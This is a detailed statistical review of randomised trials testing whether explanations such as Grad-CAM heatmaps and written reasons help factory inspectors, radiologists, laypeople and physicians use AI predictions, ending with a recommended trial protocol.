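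The radiologists with heatmaps outperformed the AI on balanced accuracy, by 1.6 points, but not on the share of all images they judged correctly. They found 90% of the lesions, compared with the AI's 71%, but also flagged 23% of the healthy X-rays, compared with its 7%. Overall, the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images, or 90%, while the radiologists were right on 79% with heatmaps and 71% without. The radiologists do better on balanced accuracy because it gives one lesion as much weight as six healthy X-rays. That weight may even be too low for a disease as serious as lung cancer, but choosing it is a judgement about how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm, not about how skilled the radiologists or the AI are.

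The average radiologist's median time per image was 10.71 seconds with black-box AI and 10.29 seconds with explained AI, and the difference was again not significant. Both are about a quarter of the time available, so a lack of time cannot explain the false alarms.

### Where the gains came from

The identity $A = pF + (1-p)O$, applied to the preprint's following and overruling rates, splits each gain in ordinary accuracy into the part from following the AI when it was right and the part from overruling it when it was wrong. The AI was right on 195 of the 200 boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays, so $p$ is 0.975 for the boards and 0.9 for the X-rays.

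| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy $p$ | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Following rate, black-box → explained | 93.5% → 98.6% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Overruling rate, black-box → explained | 86.4% → 96.9% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Contribution of following | +4.97 points | +8.73 points |
| Contribution of overruling | +0.26 points | −0.69 points |
| Change in accuracy | +5.23 points | +8.04 points |

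Both rates rose in the factory, as we would expect if workers use the heatmap to check the AI. The overruling rate rose more, by 10.5 points against 5.1, but it applies only to the five boards the AI got wrong. The average worker corrected 4.8 of those errors with the heatmap and 4.3 without it. About 95% of the gain in accuracy came from workers following correct predictions more often.

The proportions are similar for balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to missed defects. If all the additional corrections had been defects the AI had missed, they would have accounted for about 0.9 points of the total 7.7-point gain.

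The missed defects suggest that "following the AI" involved more than obedience. A worker with black-box AI accepted 0.7 wrong predictions on average but missed five defective boards. At least four of those must therefore have been boards that the AI had correctly scored below 90 and the worker approved anyway. Presumably the worker saw the low score, searched the board for a few seconds, found nothing and decided that the AI was mistaken. A red patch on the defective component makes that much less likely. On good boards, a map with no red patch can reassure a worker who would otherwise have rejected the board over a harmless irregularity.

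Radiologists with heatmaps followed correct predictions more often than those with black-box AI, but overruled wrong ones less often. Their rejection rate fell by about a third for correct predictions, from 27.6% to 17.9%, but by only about an eighth for wrong ones, from 57.7% to 50.8%. Pure persuasion would also have lowered both rates, but by the same proportion. The heatmaps seem to have persuaded radiologists more readily when the AI was right, which means they carried some useful information.

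However, the estimate for wrong predictions is based on five X-rays, two in which the AI missed a lesion and three in which it raised a false alarm. The average radiologist overruled 2.9 of these five with black-box AI and 2.5 with explained AI. This difference could disappear or become much larger with five different X-rays, and the preprint reports no significance test for it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that heatmaps help radiologists catch the AI's errors, but it is also too limited to conclude that they make radiologists worse at it.

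That claim is central to how the researchers interpret their work. In the introduction, they expect experts with explanations to follow correct predictions more often and to overrule wrong ones more often. In the discussion, they say these two changes are the main reason the experts performed better. In *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article about the factory experiment, Senoner and Feuerriegel write that workers with heatmaps "knew better when to trust the AI". The factory results fit this account, even if overruling wrong predictions contributed little to the total improvement. The radiology results fit only the claim that experts with explanations follow correct predictions more often.

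One likely reason for the difference is that a heatmap is easier to check on a circuit board than on a chest X-ray. All faultless boards of one type look alike, and each worker had a photograph of one on the screen, so the worker could check a red patch by comparing the same spot on the two photographs. Healthy chests vary from patient to patient, so a radiologist has no such reference and must judge a coloured patch from experience. The workers' heatmaps also marked departures from a faultless board, which are close to what the workers were looking for, whereas a radiologist can agree that a region marked by Grad-CAM looks unusual without being able to tell whether it is a lesion.

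The quality of the AI may also have contributed. Workers who had seen the factory's AI be right on board after board could easily notice its rare errors. The AI for X-rays was wrong on one image in ten, and even some of its correct predictions would have looked doubtful to radiologists who suspected lesions in many healthy lungs. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

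### The replication with laypeople

In July 2021, Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people from Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. They chose circuit boards over X-rays because a layperson can compare a board with a reference photograph. Participants received $5 and could earn up to $3 more for correctly labelling defects. The team aimed for about 600 people but ended up with 430, half of the 861 who started. Many of the others failed the tutorial, gave up or ran out of time.

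This was the only one of the three experiments with an arm without AI, in which people still had the reference photograph.

| | No AI | Black-box AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 151 | 137 |
| Detection rate | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Specificity (derived) | 91.2% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |

Without AI, laypeople missed almost half of the defects. Their ordinary accuracy was 86%, the same as if they had approved every board. The score raised their detection rate by 12.8 percentage points, and the heatmap raised it by another 11.3. The heatmap improved their accuracy on good boards much less, where the score had already prevented most of the false alarms.

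As in the factory, both rates rose with the heatmap. Laypeople followed 95.2% of correct predictions with the heatmap and 92.9% without it, and they overruled 79.1% of wrong predictions with it and 65.8% without it. Following more of the correct predictions again accounts for most of the gain in ordinary accuracy, 2.2 of 2.6 points. The AI had again caught most of the defects that people missed. With black-box AI, the average layperson missed nine defective boards but accepted fewer than two wrong predictions, so the AI had correctly given at least seven of the nine a low score.

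The researchers had expected explanations to help laypeople less than experts, who can compare the heatmap with what they know. Explanations did raise laypeople's balanced accuracy less, by 6.3 points compared with 7.7 for experts, but the difference is much smaller than its margin of error. The gains in detection rate were practically the same. These results give little reason to think that expertise makes a heatmap more useful when a reference photograph supplies the knowledge needed for the task.

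Expertise did affect how well people performed. Laypeople with heatmaps were still 8 points less accurate than the AI alone, and about as accurate as the factory workers without heatmaps. The heatmaps also didn't make laypeople's results more uniform, although they had done so for the factory workers.

The factory trial in Zug had no arm in which workers did the task without AI, so it cannot show whether the score alone helped them, or whether workers with heatmaps did better than both the AI and workers on their own. The online experiment cannot settle this either, because laypeople clearly benefited from the score alone, but experienced workers may already have been good at the task.

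### How far the results reach

The factory sample is small, with 48 people from one shift at one site. Senoner and colleagues reply that they tested everyone available and that the effect was large enough to detect in a sample that size. The second point uses the result to justify the sample size. Small trials produce significant results mainly when their estimates happen to be large, so those results tend to exaggerate the effect. The online replication is a better answer, since a much larger group showed a similar effect. It extends the finding to other people, but not to other products, because it used the same 200 photographs, the same AI and the same five errors.

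The small number of AI errors limits what either professional trial can show about over-reliance. More participants would not help, because they would all judge the same five mistakes. If the factory's AI had failed on boards where the heatmap pointed convincingly at a harmless spot or left a defect blue, the overruling rate might have changed in the opposite direction. To learn how heatmaps affect people when the AI is wrong, researchers need many more AI errors, of several kinds.

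The high share of defects in the trial also affects how useful the heatmap would be in a factory. If the factory workers' rates carried over to a line where 1% of boards are defective, the heatmap would help them catch about one more defective board and avoid about 44 needless rejections in every 1,000 boards inspected. More of the benefit would come from sparing good boards, and less from catching defects, than in the trial.

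All three experiments tested only heatmaps. The researchers justify this choice by noting that heatmaps are standard for images and that visual inspection is common in many industries and medical specialties. For the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, they also generated heatmaps with two other methods. The average correlation with the original Grad-CAM maps was 0.92 for DeepLIFT and 0.63 for layer-wise relevance propagation, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the results did not depend heavily on the choice of Grad-CAM, although maps correlated at 0.63 could still look different. No radiologist made decisions with the alternative maps, and the correlations are not evidence about other types of explanation, such as written reasons or similar cases. The researchers call for tests of different explanations in different kinds of work.

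Three of the five researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Julian Senoner, Bernhard Kratzwald and Torbjørn Netland founded EthonAI, which sells AI for detecting quality defects, according to Startupticker.ch's *CHF 1.2 million to bring AI-powered quality management to manufacturing*. Tech.eu's *EthonAI secures €15.3M Series A for AI-Driven manufacturing analytics* (2024) gives the founding year as 2021, the year of the factory experiment. Siemens now uses EthonAI's product and offers it to customers. The preprint discloses that Netland received funding from Siemens and states that the funders had no control over the study, but its competing interests statement does not mention EthonAI.

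Senoner and Kratzwald ran the factory experiment themselves. Simon Schallmoser, who is not among the founders, ran the one with radiologists, where the effect was smaller. Preregistration makes it harder to choose favourable analyses, and nothing in the figures looks wrong. The accuracy calculated from how often participants followed or overruled the AI matches the accuracy calculated from the detection rates and specificities. Still, a replication by a team without a stake in the outcome would greatly strengthen the evidence from the factory experiment.

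The most consequential design choice may have been not telling participants how accurate the AI was. In the factory, nearly the whole benefit of the heatmap came from workers accepting correct predictions that they would otherwise have rejected. Workers who knew that the AI was right on 97.5% of boards might have accepted more of them without a heatmap. If workers in the black-box arm had always followed the AI's score, they would have closed 7.0 points of the 7.7-point gap between the arms. A statement of the AI's accuracy is easier to provide than a heatmap, but no arm of the trial tested it. The researchers argue for human judgement because dust or a change in the light can always cause new errors, and a worker who always follows the score will catch none of them.

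If the radiologists had simply adopted the AI's answers, they would have raised far fewer false alarms, but their detection rate would have fallen from 90% to 71%. With the heatmap, they avoided about four false alarms in 43 healthy X-rays and found as many lesions as without it.

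## How to estimate the effect of the explanation

In the factory trial, 48 people made all 9,600 judgements. An analyst who treated each judgement as independent evidence would be far too confident about the heatmap's effect. Senoner and colleagues avoided this mistake and published enough detail for outsiders to check most of the steps from individual decisions to the estimated effect.

### Counting people instead of judgements

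The researchers assigned people to the two arms, not boards. A careless worker is careless on many boards, so one person's 200 judgements resemble each other, and the last of them adds much less information than the first judgement of a new worker would. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person makes $m$ judgements, the variance of an arm's average exceeds what independent judgements would give by a factor called the design effect:

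$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would carry the same information.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of $\rho$ for the defective boards. The 48 workers each judged 28 of them, for a total of 1,344 judgements. If these were independent, the 11-point difference in detection rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The actual standard error, calculated from one detection rate per worker, is 3.7 points. The design effect is the ratio of the two variances, about 4.1, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.12. The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 330 independent judgements.

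Even a small $\rho$ matters when each person judges many items. With $\rho = 0.1$ and 200 boards per person, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, so 9,600 judgements carry about as much information as 459 independent ones. Trials with few cases per person are affected less. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had each clinician make decisions about four patients and planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, which implies a design effect of only 1.3 to 2.2.

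The simplest way to account for repeated judgements by the same person is to summarise them as one number, such as the person's balanced accuracy, and then compare the arms. Senoner and colleagues did this with 22 people in one arm and 26 in the other. If they had treated the judgements as independent, the standard error of their 7.7-point effect would have been about 0.9 points instead of 2.2.

### The t-test and the regression

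Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is an arm's average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores and $n$ is the number of people in it, with subscript 1 for explained AI and 0 for black-box AI. Unlike the older Student's version, Welch's test does not assume that scores vary equally in both arms. This suits the factory data, because scores varied much less among workers with heatmaps than among the others. Levene's test for unequal variances gave P = 0.002 for balanced accuracy. A P-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference.

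Senoner and colleagues used one-sided Welch tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. When the result goes in that direction, the one-sided P-value is about half the two-sided one. For the radiologists' balanced accuracy, the one-sided test gave P = 0.004 and the two-sided test in the regression gave P = 0.010. The researchers had registered a direction in advance, so they did not switch to the easier test after seeing the data. But a one-sided test for improvement cannot detect harm. The radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's errors, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and a one-sided test for an increase would give a P-value above 0.5 however large the drop was. Because explanations can mislead people, a two-sided test is the better default.

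The same comparison can take the form of a regression, with one row of data per person:

$$Y_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Treatment}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is the balanced accuracy of person $i$, and $\text{Treatment}_i$ is 1 for explained AI and 0 for black-box AI. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between the person's balanced accuracy and their arm's average. The intercept $b_0$ is the average of the black-box arm, 88.6%, and $b_1$ is the treatment effect, 7.653 points with a standard error of 2.178.

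With 48 people and two estimated coefficients, 46 degrees of freedom remain, and the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.013 for a 95% interval:

$$7.653 \pm 2.013 \times 2.178 = 3.3 \text{ to } 12.0 \text{ points}$$

If researchers repeated the trial many times with new workers, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) recommends reporting such an interval instead of only whether the result was significant, because the interval shows which effects are compatible with the data. If a factory needed a gain of at least 5 points to justify the cost of heatmaps, the Siemens result would not settle whether the gain is that large, even though it is highly significant.

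Ordinary regression, like Student's t-test, assumes equal variances in both arms, so this interval is probably a little too narrow. For example, standard deviations of 10 points with black-box AI and 4.5 with explained AI would fit the published standard error. Welch's formula would then give a standard error of 2.3 and an interval of roughly 2.9 to 12.4 points. The conclusion would be the same, but standard errors that allow for unequal variances avoid the problem.

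### What control variables add

Randomisation makes the arms comparable on average, so the estimate needs no control variables to be unbiased. Controls can still correct for chance imbalances and reduce the standard error by explaining some of the variation between people. Senoner and colleagues added controls in three steps. The table shows the effect on balanced accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

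| Controls | Factory workers | Radiologists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 (2.2) | 4.7 (1.8) | 6.3 (1.7) |
| Background | 8.1 (2.1) | 4.6 (1.8) | 5.8 (1.7) |
| Background and IT skills | 7.5 (2.1) | 4.5 (1.9) | 5.8 (1.7) |
| Background, IT skills and decision speed | 7.5 (2.1) | 4.5 (1.9) | 5.6 (1.7) |

"Background" means age, gender, education and years at Siemens for the workers, years of experience for the radiologists, and age, gender and education for the laypeople.

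Controlling for age, schooling and experience barely changes the estimates, which is reassuring, but it barely changes the standard errors either, so these variables evidently explain little of the variation in how well people inspect boards. A short test before randomisation would be a much better control, because a person's score on practice boards should predict their score in the trial. If the two scores have correlation $r$, controlling for the first reduces the unexplained variance to $1 - r^2$ of its original value. With $r = 0.7$, that is about half, so the trial needs only about half as many people for the same precision.

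Decision speed is a riskier control because the researchers measured it after the treatment had begun. Suppose a heatmap makes everyone a second faster. A worker who takes five seconds per board with a heatmap would have taken six without it. Comparing that worker with a five-second worker in the black-box arm means comparing a naturally slower, perhaps more careful, person with a faster one, so randomisation no longer protects the comparison. The control also removes any part of the heatmap's effect that comes from giving people more time. In the factory, speed was almost the same in both arms, and controlling for it only moved the estimate from 7.513 to 7.508.

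IT skills have a milder version of the same problem. Participants rated their own skills in a questionnaire after the task, and someone who had just found the task easy may have given a higher rating. Age and years of service don't have this problem.

### Scores with a ceiling

Balanced accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3%. A linear regression's predictions have no upper limit, so it can predict impossible scores, especially once it includes controls. The difference between the two group averages is still a valid estimate of the treatment effect. However, the linear model assumes that the heatmap adds the same number of points to everyone's score, which cannot be true for someone who already scores 95% without it.

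As a check, Senoner and colleagues fitted quasi-binomial models, which work with the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{Treatment}_i + \text{controls}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected score as a share between 0 and 1. The model's predictions always stay in that range, and the variance shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 1. "Quasi" means that the model estimates the overall amount of variation from the data instead of assuming the amount that independent coin tosses would produce.

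The factory estimates of $b_1$ range from 1.18 to 1.30, depending on the controls. An estimate of 1.175, for example, multiplies the odds by $e^{1.175} = 3.2$. This raises the black-box average from 88.6% (odds of 7.8 to 1) to 96.2% (25 to 1), almost exactly the average in the explained arm. The same coefficient would raise a worker at 70% to 88%, but a worker at 95% only to 98.4%. For the radiologists, $b_1$ is about 0.3, which multiplies the odds by 1.35. All these estimates are statistically significant, so the ceiling did not create the effect.

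### Who stays in the analysis

A registered rule excluded Siemens workers who took longer than 35 minutes. It removed 5 of the 28 workers in the black-box arm (18%) and 1 of the 28 in the explained arm (4%). An imbalance at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

If the heatmap helped people finish, the exclusion would have undone part of the randomisation, because it would have removed slow workers from one arm and kept similar workers in the other. The bias could go either way, depending on whether slow workers are struggling or thorough. In the online experiment, slightly more people timed out with heatmaps (31) than without them (26), which suggests that the factory imbalance was due to chance.

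The safest approach is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their assigned arm. Senoner and colleagues report it along with other variants. The table gives the effect of the heatmap in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Workers excluded | Workers analysed | Balanced accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 8.1 (2.8) | 11.6 (5.0) |
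| Time-outs | 50 | 7.9 (3.0) | 12.2 (5.5) |
| The worker who approved every board | 55 | 6.8 (2.4) | 8.7 (4.1) |
| Time-outs and the worker who approved every board | 49 | 6.3 (2.6) | 8.6 (4.5) |
| Two extremely low scorers | 54 | 8.1 (2.0) | 11.0 (3.4) |
| Everyone covered by the registered rules | 48 | 7.7 (2.2) | 11.0 (3.7) |

With all 56 workers included, the effect on balanced accuracy is 8.1 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 13.7. The exclusions therefore did not inflate the result, but they made it look more precise. The researchers do not explain how they scored the boards that slow workers never reached.

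The only estimate in the table that is not significant is the 8.6-point effect on the detection rate among 49 workers. That sample is the main one plus one worker with heatmaps, whom the researchers had excluded for scoring more than three standard deviations below the arm's average. The change in the averages shows that this worker caught about eight of the 28 defects and had a balanced accuracy of about 58%. The worker may not have been trying, but someone confused by the heatmap would produce the same numbers. Excluding people for doing badly can therefore hide the harm that a trial should detect, even if the researchers registered the rule in advance.

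The radiology result is more fragile. It is 4.4 points among the 118 radiologists who completed the study, and variants of the analysis give 4.0 to 5.3. The lowest estimate, which excludes only one radiologist, who gave the same answer for all 50 X-rays, just misses statistical significance. Another four radiologists dropped out after the tutorial and are not in any of the analyses.

### Modelling every judgement

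One score per person is simple and hard to get wrong, but it discards information about the boards. A mixed-effects logistic regression keeps every judgement and accounts for the resemblances between them:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 C_j + \beta_3 T_i C_j + u_i + v_j$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ judges case $j$ correctly. $T_i$ is 1 if the person has AI with explanations, and $C_j$ is 1 if the AI is right about the case. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ stand for the person's skill and the ease of the case. The model treats them as draws from two normal distributions and estimates the spread of each distribution, rather than estimating every $u_i$ and $v_j$ freely.

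*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses random effects for participants and items, because answers from the same person or about the same item are not independent. The sepsis trial does the same for clinicians and patient cases.

With the product $T_i C_j$ in the model, the effect of the explanation is $\beta_1$ when the AI is wrong and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ when it is right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) includes the AI's correctness as a covariate in its models of accuracy and reliance. A covariate alone accounts for people doing better when the AI is right, but it constrains the explanation to shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong. An explanation that only persuades people would violate that constraint, because it would help when the AI is right and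 harm when it is wrong.

The coefficients are in log-odds. To express them in percentage points, the analyst has to predict the probability that each judgement is correct with and without the explanation, then average the differences. This average should weight defective and faultless boards as intended. Otherwise, a model of all 9,600 judgements estimates the effect on ordinary accuracy, which depends mostly on the faultless boards.

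The model above lets some boards be harder than others, but it also assumes that the heatmap helps equally on all boards with the same value of $C_j$. A heatmap may clearly highlight one defect and miss another. Adding a term $w_j T_i$, called a random slope, lets the effect vary from case to case. Without it, the interval will usually be too narrow for claims about new cases.

### From seven lesions to new patients

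Radiology researchers address this problem with multi-reader multi-case analysis, in which several readers judge the same set of cases. Hillis and Schartz distinguish three versions by what the researcher wants to generalise to. If both readers and cases count as random samples, the result applies to similar readers and similar patients. If only the cases are random, it applies to new patients but only to these readers, and if only the readers are random, it applies to new readers but only to these cases.

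The number of cases a study needs depends on whether its results should generalise to new patients, new readers, or both. In one example, five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The outcome was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Based on these data, a new study with five readers that aims for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 would need 126 cases to generalise only to patients, 166 to generalise only to readers, and 213 to generalise to both.

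The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Its guidance for makers of this software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases. A recent study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, treats both as random when it compares AUCs.

The regressions by Senoner and colleagues treat only people as random. Their intervals therefore describe what would happen if new workers judged the same 200 boards, or new radiologists the same 50 X-rays. When an arm has $n$ readers and no reader works in both arms, the model that Hillis and Schartz describe implies

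$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - \text{Cov}_2\right) + 2\left(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3\right)$$

$\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of true skill among readers, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error from the choice of cases and from readers' inconsistency. $\text{Cov}_2$ measures how much two readers in the same arm share their errors, and $\text{Cov}_3$ does the same for readers in different arms. An X-ray that is hard for everybody raises both covariances equally, so its effect cancels out. A misleading heatmap affects only the explained arm, so it raises $\text{Cov}_2$ more than $\text{Cov}_3$. The second term does not contain $n$, so only adding X-rays can reduce it, not recruiting more radiologists.

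A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the heatmap's true effect varies from image to image with a standard deviation of $\tau$ points. In the radiology experiment, with seven lesions and 43 healthy X-rays, this adds an error of

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{43}} \approx 0.2\,\tau$$

to the effect on balanced accuracy, on top of the 1.8 points that come from the sample of radiologists. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If $\tau$ is more than about 8 points, the 95% interval for new X-rays includes zero. For that, the heatmap would only have to raise success by 8 points above its average effect on some images and fall as far below it on others, which is quite plausible. The factory result is much sturdier. With 28 defective and 172 faultless boards, the added error is only $0.1\,\tau$, and $\tau$ would have to be about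 30 points before the interval reached zero.

Senoner and colleagues did not publish results for individual images, so the size of $\tau$ is unknown. They describe their findings as generalisable, which is reasonable for boards of the same four types, but seven lesions are too few to support the claim for chest X-rays.

### Better discrimination or a different threshold

An inspector can catch more defects simply by rejecting more boards. Signal detection theory separates this shift from a real improvement. It assumes that each board produces an impression of how suspicious it is, that impressions of good and of bad boards follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the inspector rejects every board above some threshold. If $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) and $z$ the function that turns a share into the corresponding point on the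 standard normal curve, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The distance between the curves, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures how well the inspector tells good boards from bad. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the inspector has no bias toward flagging or passing boards, positive when the inspector is reluctant to flag, and negative when the inspector is quick to flag.

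The same analysis applies to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. A high $d'$ means that people can tell good advice from bad, and a low $c$ means they accept advice readily. That study counts only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Senoner and colleagues did not collect participants' unaided answers in their trials with professionals, so the figures below use the overall rates at which participants followed or overruled the AI. All of the figures are approximations from group averages.

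| | $d'$ for defects or lesions | $c$ for flagging | $d'$ for advice | $c$ for accepting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, black-box AI | 2.58 | 0.37 | 2.61 | −0.21 |
| Factory workers, explained AI | 4.13 | 0.59 | 4.06 | −0.17 |
| Radiologists, black-box AI | 1.77 | −0.42 | 0.79 | −0.20 |
| Radiologists, explained AI | 2.05 | −0.28 | 0.94 | −0.45 |

Heatmaps helped factory workers to tell defective boards from good ones and right scores from wrong ones. Their thresholds changed little by comparison.

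Radiologists with the heatmap were slightly better at discriminating lesions and a little more reluctant to flag. A change of threshold alone cannot explain this result. If $d'$ had stayed at 1.77, the same reduction in false alarms would have lowered the detection rate from 90% to about 85%, but the rate did not fall. The two columns on advice suggest that the improvement came from greater reliance on the AI. Radiologists with heatmaps were much more willing to accept the AI's answer but only slightly better at judging whether it was right. The AI's own $d'$ for lesions is 2.04, so relying on it more would have moved the radiologists' results in the same direction. This reading is tentative because the advice figures depend on only five AI errors.

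Explanations can also move the threshold without improving discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw the AI's recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. Neither $d'$ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups. People with explanations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, which a study that reported only accuracy would have missed. They saw the explanation and the uncertainty cues together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

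Researchers should calculate $d'$ for each person and then average the results, because pooling people with different thresholds makes the group look less discerning than its members are. Pooling probably exaggerates the gap between the arms in the table, because factory workers with black-box AI varied more.

A perfect score makes $d'$ infinite, because $z(1)$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of chances for a hit, and does the same for false alarms. With this correction, a worker who judges all 200 Siemens boards correctly gets a $d'$ of about 4.9, while a radiologist who makes no mistakes on seven lesions and 43 healthy X-rays gets only about 3.8.

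### How many people a trial needs

The number of people per arm depends on how much scores vary between people ($s$) and on the smallest effect worth detecting ($\delta$). The standard error in the factory trial implies a spread of

$$s = \frac{2.178}{\sqrt{1/22 + 1/26}} \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

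$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 7.5^2}{3^2} = 98$$

or roughly 100 people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With 48 workers, the factory trial had 80% power only for effects of about 6 points or more. Halving the effect quadruples the sample, and more variable participants also cost more. Scores had a spread of about 9.5 points among the radiologists and 14.7 among the laypeople, so a 3-point effect would require about 160 radiologists or 375 laypeople in each arm.

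Hillis and Schartz advise choosing the smallest effect that would matter in practice, if researchers can specify it. Using the effect from an earlier trial is risky. For an effect of 7.7 points, the formula gives a sample size of only 15 people per arm, and a trial of that size would probably miss a true effect of 4 points.

The formula covers only variation among people, but simulation can also include variation among cases. Researchers fit a mixed model to pilot data, use it to generate many artificial trials, analyse each one, and count how often they detect the effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) followed this procedure with a pilot of 57 people. Power was above 80% with 300 simulated participants, and the final study had 304. Simulations for a trial of explanations should also vary the number of cases, especially the number of AI errors.

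### A recommended protocol

1. **Identical predictions.** Both arms see the same cases, the same scores and the same information about the AI's accuracy. Only one arm sees the explanation.

2. **Enough AI errors.** If the explanation's effect varies by 15 points from one error to the next, five errors leave an uncertainty of about 19 points either way, however many people take part. Forty errors reduce it to about 5. An AI as good as the one at Siemens would need 1,600 boards to make 40 errors, or almost four and a half hours of inspection at ten seconds per board, so researchers will usually have to add errors on purpose. The FDA advises against selecting cases by how the software performed on them. That is sound advice for a trial that reports only overall accuracy, but less of a problem for one that reports right and wrong predictions separately.

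3. **Preregistered outcomes.** Before collecting data, the researchers name one main outcome, the smallest effect that matters, the statistical model and a two-sided test. They also state whether the result is supposed to apply to new people, new cases or both.

4. **All randomised participants analysed.** Tutorials, attention checks and a short skill test come before randomisation, where they cannot bias the comparison. Afterwards everyone stays in the main analysis, including people who run out of time or do badly, and the plan says how to score unfinished cases.

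5. **Results split by whether the AI was right.** The report gives the following rate and the overruling rate for each arm, with intervals that cover both people and cases. A factory or hospital can then weight the two rates by how often its own AI is right and wrong, and estimate the benefit it should expect. The estimate will be somewhat off if people in the trial saw the AI fail more often than it does at work and trusted it less as a result.

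## Randomised trials of image and text explanations for physicians

Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested written explanations on physicians. Their results seem to conflict, but neither trial gives a reliable ranking of the explanations. Primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions gained least from an AI that gave written reasons, while radiologists did best with one that set out its reasoning step by step. The differences between explanations in the skin trial could easily be due to chance, and the AI's accuracy differed between arms in the radiology trial.

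### Four aids for diagnosing skin conditions

Xu and colleagues ran separate experiments with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, and randomly assigned each participant to one of four arms. Participants in the black-box arm saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Those in the other three arms also saw either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the predicted label, or reasons written by GPT-4V. An image classifier made every prediction, so the AI was equally accurate in all four arms.

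The researchers also randomised when participants saw the AI's output. Half diagnosed each image alone, then saw the output and answered again. The other half saw the output first, then reviewed their answer without it. The comparisons between aids measure the change from an unaided first answer, so they seem to use only the half that diagnosed alone first. The published standard errors fit this reading, which would leave about 80 laypeople and only about 20 physicians for each aid.

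*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. Its abstract, which appears in Stanford's *All Publications*, has the same sample sizes and broadly the same conclusions as the December 2025 preprint. The results for each arm below come from the preprint.

### Laypeople followed the written reasons, right or wrong

The laypeople judged 12 photographs, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. For each person, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not statistically significant.

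The table shows how each aid changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's unaided answers.

| Aid | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The aids that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly persuade people to agree with the AI. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons added 11.3 points to the gap between performance when the AI was right and when it was wrong (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6, P = 0.032). Of the three explanations, only this one had a significant effect on the gap, and the effect would not remain significant after correcting for the three tests.

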